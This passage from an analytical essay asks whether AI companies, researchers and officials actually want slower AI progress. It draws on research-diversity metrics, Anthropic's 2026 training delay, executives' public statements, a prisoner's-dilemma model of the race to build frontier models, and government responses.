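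Another approach is to measure how widely a field spreads its effort. Joel Klinger, Juan Mateos-Garcia and Konstantinos Stathoulopoulos did so for AI papers on arXiv in *A Narrowing of AI Research?* (2020). One of their measures was Rao–Stirling diversity, which takes account of how different the topics are as well as how evenly papers are divided among them. Counting each pair of topics once, it is

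$$D=\sum_{i<j}d_{ij}\,p_ip_j,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of papers on topic $i$ and $d_{ij}$ is the distance between topics $i$ and $j$.

Suppose the distance between language models and image generators is 0.2, and each is 0.8 away from logical planning. If the three topics have 40%, 30% and 30% of the papers, in that order, $D$ is 0.19. If they have 70%, 25% and 5%, $D$ is 0.07. Moving papers from image generators to language models changes $D$ much less than moving the same number out of planning, because the first two topics are similar.

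Klinger and colleagues found that the diversity of AI research had stopped growing in recent years. Research involving companies was less diverse than research at universities and concentrated on methods that need large amounts of data and computing power.

Both studies used papers from before ChatGPT. A more recent study of the natural sciences, by Qianyue Hao, Fengli Xu, Yong Li and James Evans in *Nature* (2026), found that research done with AI tools covered a range of topics about 5% narrower than other research. That shows how a popular tool can draw people toward the same questions, but not whether AI researchers have narrowed their own work. Repeating Birhane's study on papers from 2026 would take much less work than the original, since an AI model could code thousands of them once investigators had checked its coding against human readers'. Repeating Klinger's would require more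 care in defining topics. If "language models" remained one category, the field would look very narrow even if researchers were using the same models to study hundreds of different problems.

Counts of papers on scaling can also be misleading, because researchers go where the jobs are. Suppose 60 of 100 researchers prefer other methods, but 75 of the 100 available jobs are in groups that work on large models. If everyone takes a job and works on their group's topic, about three-quarters of the papers will be on scaling, even though most of the researchers prefer other methods.

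Something like this has probably happened. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in *Science* in 2023 that companies' share of the largest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. Anyone who wanted to work on such models increasingly needed a company's computers. But lack of access can also hide a belief in scaling. A professor who is sure that progress will come from larger models may publish on small ones because she can't afford anything else. A company researcher who agrees with her may not be allowed to publish at all.

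A better test would be to give computing time to randomly chosen applicants and see what they do with it. If they turned to larger models much more often than the applicants who weren't chosen, lack of access had been holding them back. If they mostly ran more experiments with other methods, their earlier papers had been a fair guide to their interests.

### Four chief executives and an accusation

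On 12 September 2026, Amodei called for companies to improve their models more slowly. Within nine hours, Elon Musk had written "Dario is right", Altman had agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", and Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, had called the direction correct but said the details still needed work (Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*).

This is good evidence that the leading laboratories were willing to endorse slower development in public, and it counts against the idea that everyone in charge openly favours maximum speed. It is weaker evidence of how much slower they want to go, since Amodei said that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress. The other three replied in public after he had spoken, so their answers weren't independent.

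All four also had interests at stake. Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was then leading the race and preparing to sell shares. Berkowitz suggested that putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid harsher rules, with midterm elections less than two months away.

David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily. He said that if they didn't, their call was "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would be shaping the rules to suit themselves. When Amodei proposed legislation on 30 November that included mandatory risk assessments and outside audits, Sacks repeated the charge. VandeHei and Allen quote him as arguing that such requirements are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but small developers can't.

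Sacks is right that fixed costs weigh more heavily on small companies. A $5 million audit would take 0.05% of a company's revenue if it earns $10 billion, and half if it earns $10 million. Whether small developers would pay depends on which models the law covers. But someone who sincerely fears AI could support a rule that also helps his company, so we can't infer from the accusation what speed Amodei prefers.

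### A six-week delay

Sacks's dare proposed a useful test, since a company that slows down alone has to give something up. Anthropic announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that it had gone some way toward meeting that test. It had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company would also experiment with waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on more capable ones.

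Amodei called the delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a lead of three months, six weeks would be almost half of it. But how much the delay sets Anthropic back depends on what it would otherwise have done. In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one reader asked whether Anthropic had simply finished training one set of models and would spend the time refining them, as it might have done anyway. Another replied that Anthropic was also moving researchers from capabilities to safety, which is harder to explain as a normal break between models. The evaluators now working inside Anthropic could help settle this by comparing the new schedule with plans written before it decided on the delay.

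Other decisions give conflicting evidence about the companies' attitudes toward speed. Over two weeks in June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published warnings that AI was advancing too fast for regulation to keep up, while both released their most powerful models yet and filed to go public, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks*. Judged by August alone, OpenAI would seem the more cautious company. It slowed the release of its Astra model over cybersecurity risks, while Anthropic, usually the more cautious of the two in public, said that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary (Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026)).

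Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic is still racing to build superintelligence. Amodei partly concedes this, writing that "being ahead also accelerates the field", but he thinks a leading company can pull its rivals toward safer practices. Mowshowitz thinks those practices fall far short of what is needed, so the gain doesn't justify the extra speed. They disagree about the effects of Anthropic's conduct, and Amodei could be wrong about those effects while sincerely wanting everyone to go slower.

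### Why people who want to slow down may keep going

Ines trains large models for a living although she wishes progress were much slower, and a whole company can be in the same position.

Suppose two laboratories must each decide whether to slow down or continue at full speed. The numbers show how good each outcome is for the laboratory making the choice.

| Its own choice | Rival slows down | Rival continues |
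|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 3 | 0 |
| Continue | 4 | 1 |

Each laboratory does better by continuing, whatever its rival does. Both therefore continue and get 1, although both would prefer to slow down together and get 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

If the 3 and the 1 are swapped, the numbers describe a laboratory that prefers a fast race to a shared slowdown. That laboratory also continues regardless of what its rival does. In both cases, an outsider sees two laboratories racing and can't tell whether they wish they could stop.

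Anthropic's experience in early 2026 shows why a company might expect to lose by holding back alone. It refused to allow the US military certain uses of its models, and the Defense Department stopped using them and labelled the company a supply chain risk. Hours later, OpenAI announced its own deal with the department, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). The dispute was about military use, not speed, but a laboratory that slowed down alone could also expect to lose customers to its rivals.

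Fear of a less careful rival can have the same effect as fear of losing money. In the discussion of Anthropic's delay, the commenter RogerDearnaley imagined someone who thinks AI has an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic moves quickly, but only 60% if a rival gets there first. If that person thinks the chance would be 90% if everyone went slowly, he should campaign for a general slowdown and keep building until it comes. Doing both would look hypocritical, but it would follow from his beliefs.

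The situation stops being a prisoner's dilemma if the reward for racing ahead alone falls from 4 to 2, perhaps because a rushed model is dangerous to its own developer. Each laboratory would then prefer to slow down when its rival does. Let $p$ be the probability a laboratory assigns to its rival slowing down. Slowing down is worth $3p$ on average, and continuing is worth $2p+(1-p)$, or $1+p$, so the laboratory should slow down if $p$ is more than one half. Two laboratories that both want to slow down could still race because neither trusts the other, and reliable inspections might be enough to stop them. With the reward at 4, inspections alone wouldn't help, because a laboratory that knew its rival had slowed would still gain by continuing. Changing that would take penalties, which is presumably why Amodei wants a law.

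People who agree that AI should slow down can also recommend different conduct because they disagree about China. Amodei thinks American companies can safely slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese ones, and he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Lifland (2026) prefers to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume, as slowly as possible, only if China seemed determined to race regardless. They disagree largely about how long safety research will take. Lifland expects it to take many years, which is more time than any American lead could provide.

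### What officials have done

Policy leaders face a similar problem with rival governments, and their conduct is no easier to interpret. On 29 September 2026, Trump had six companies sign a one-page accord on AI safety that he described as "morally binding". It calls for outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, but leaves the companies to police themselves. He vowed the same day not to "stifle" AI. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Sacks presented it as proof that companies were accepting responsibility.

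The accord suggests that Trump wants AI development to continue with few legal limits. It doesn't show whether he would want the same pace if China agreed to slow down. Within days he rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026), yet Amodei credits the White House with setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Officials could support a hotline whether they want to win the race or fear it.

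Congress had passed no new law on the subject eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, as VandeHei and Allen noted, but that is poor evidence that legislators want speed. Some had begged the Speaker in September to keep the House in session to deal with AI, according to Berkowitz. Others may have disliked the AI executives more than what they were saying. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that Washington was losing patience with the executives and increasingly saw them as a political liability.

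The most informative conduct would be how companies and governments respond to rules that bind everyone at once. A company that says it races only because its rivals do can't give that reason for opposing a law that slows them all equally. If it lobbies to weaken such a law and can't point to a flaw in the law's details or to foreign rivals the law doesn't reach, it probably prefers speed. The same applies to a government that rejects a treaty when it could verify compliance. Support is harder to interpret, because a company can back a bill it expects to fail.
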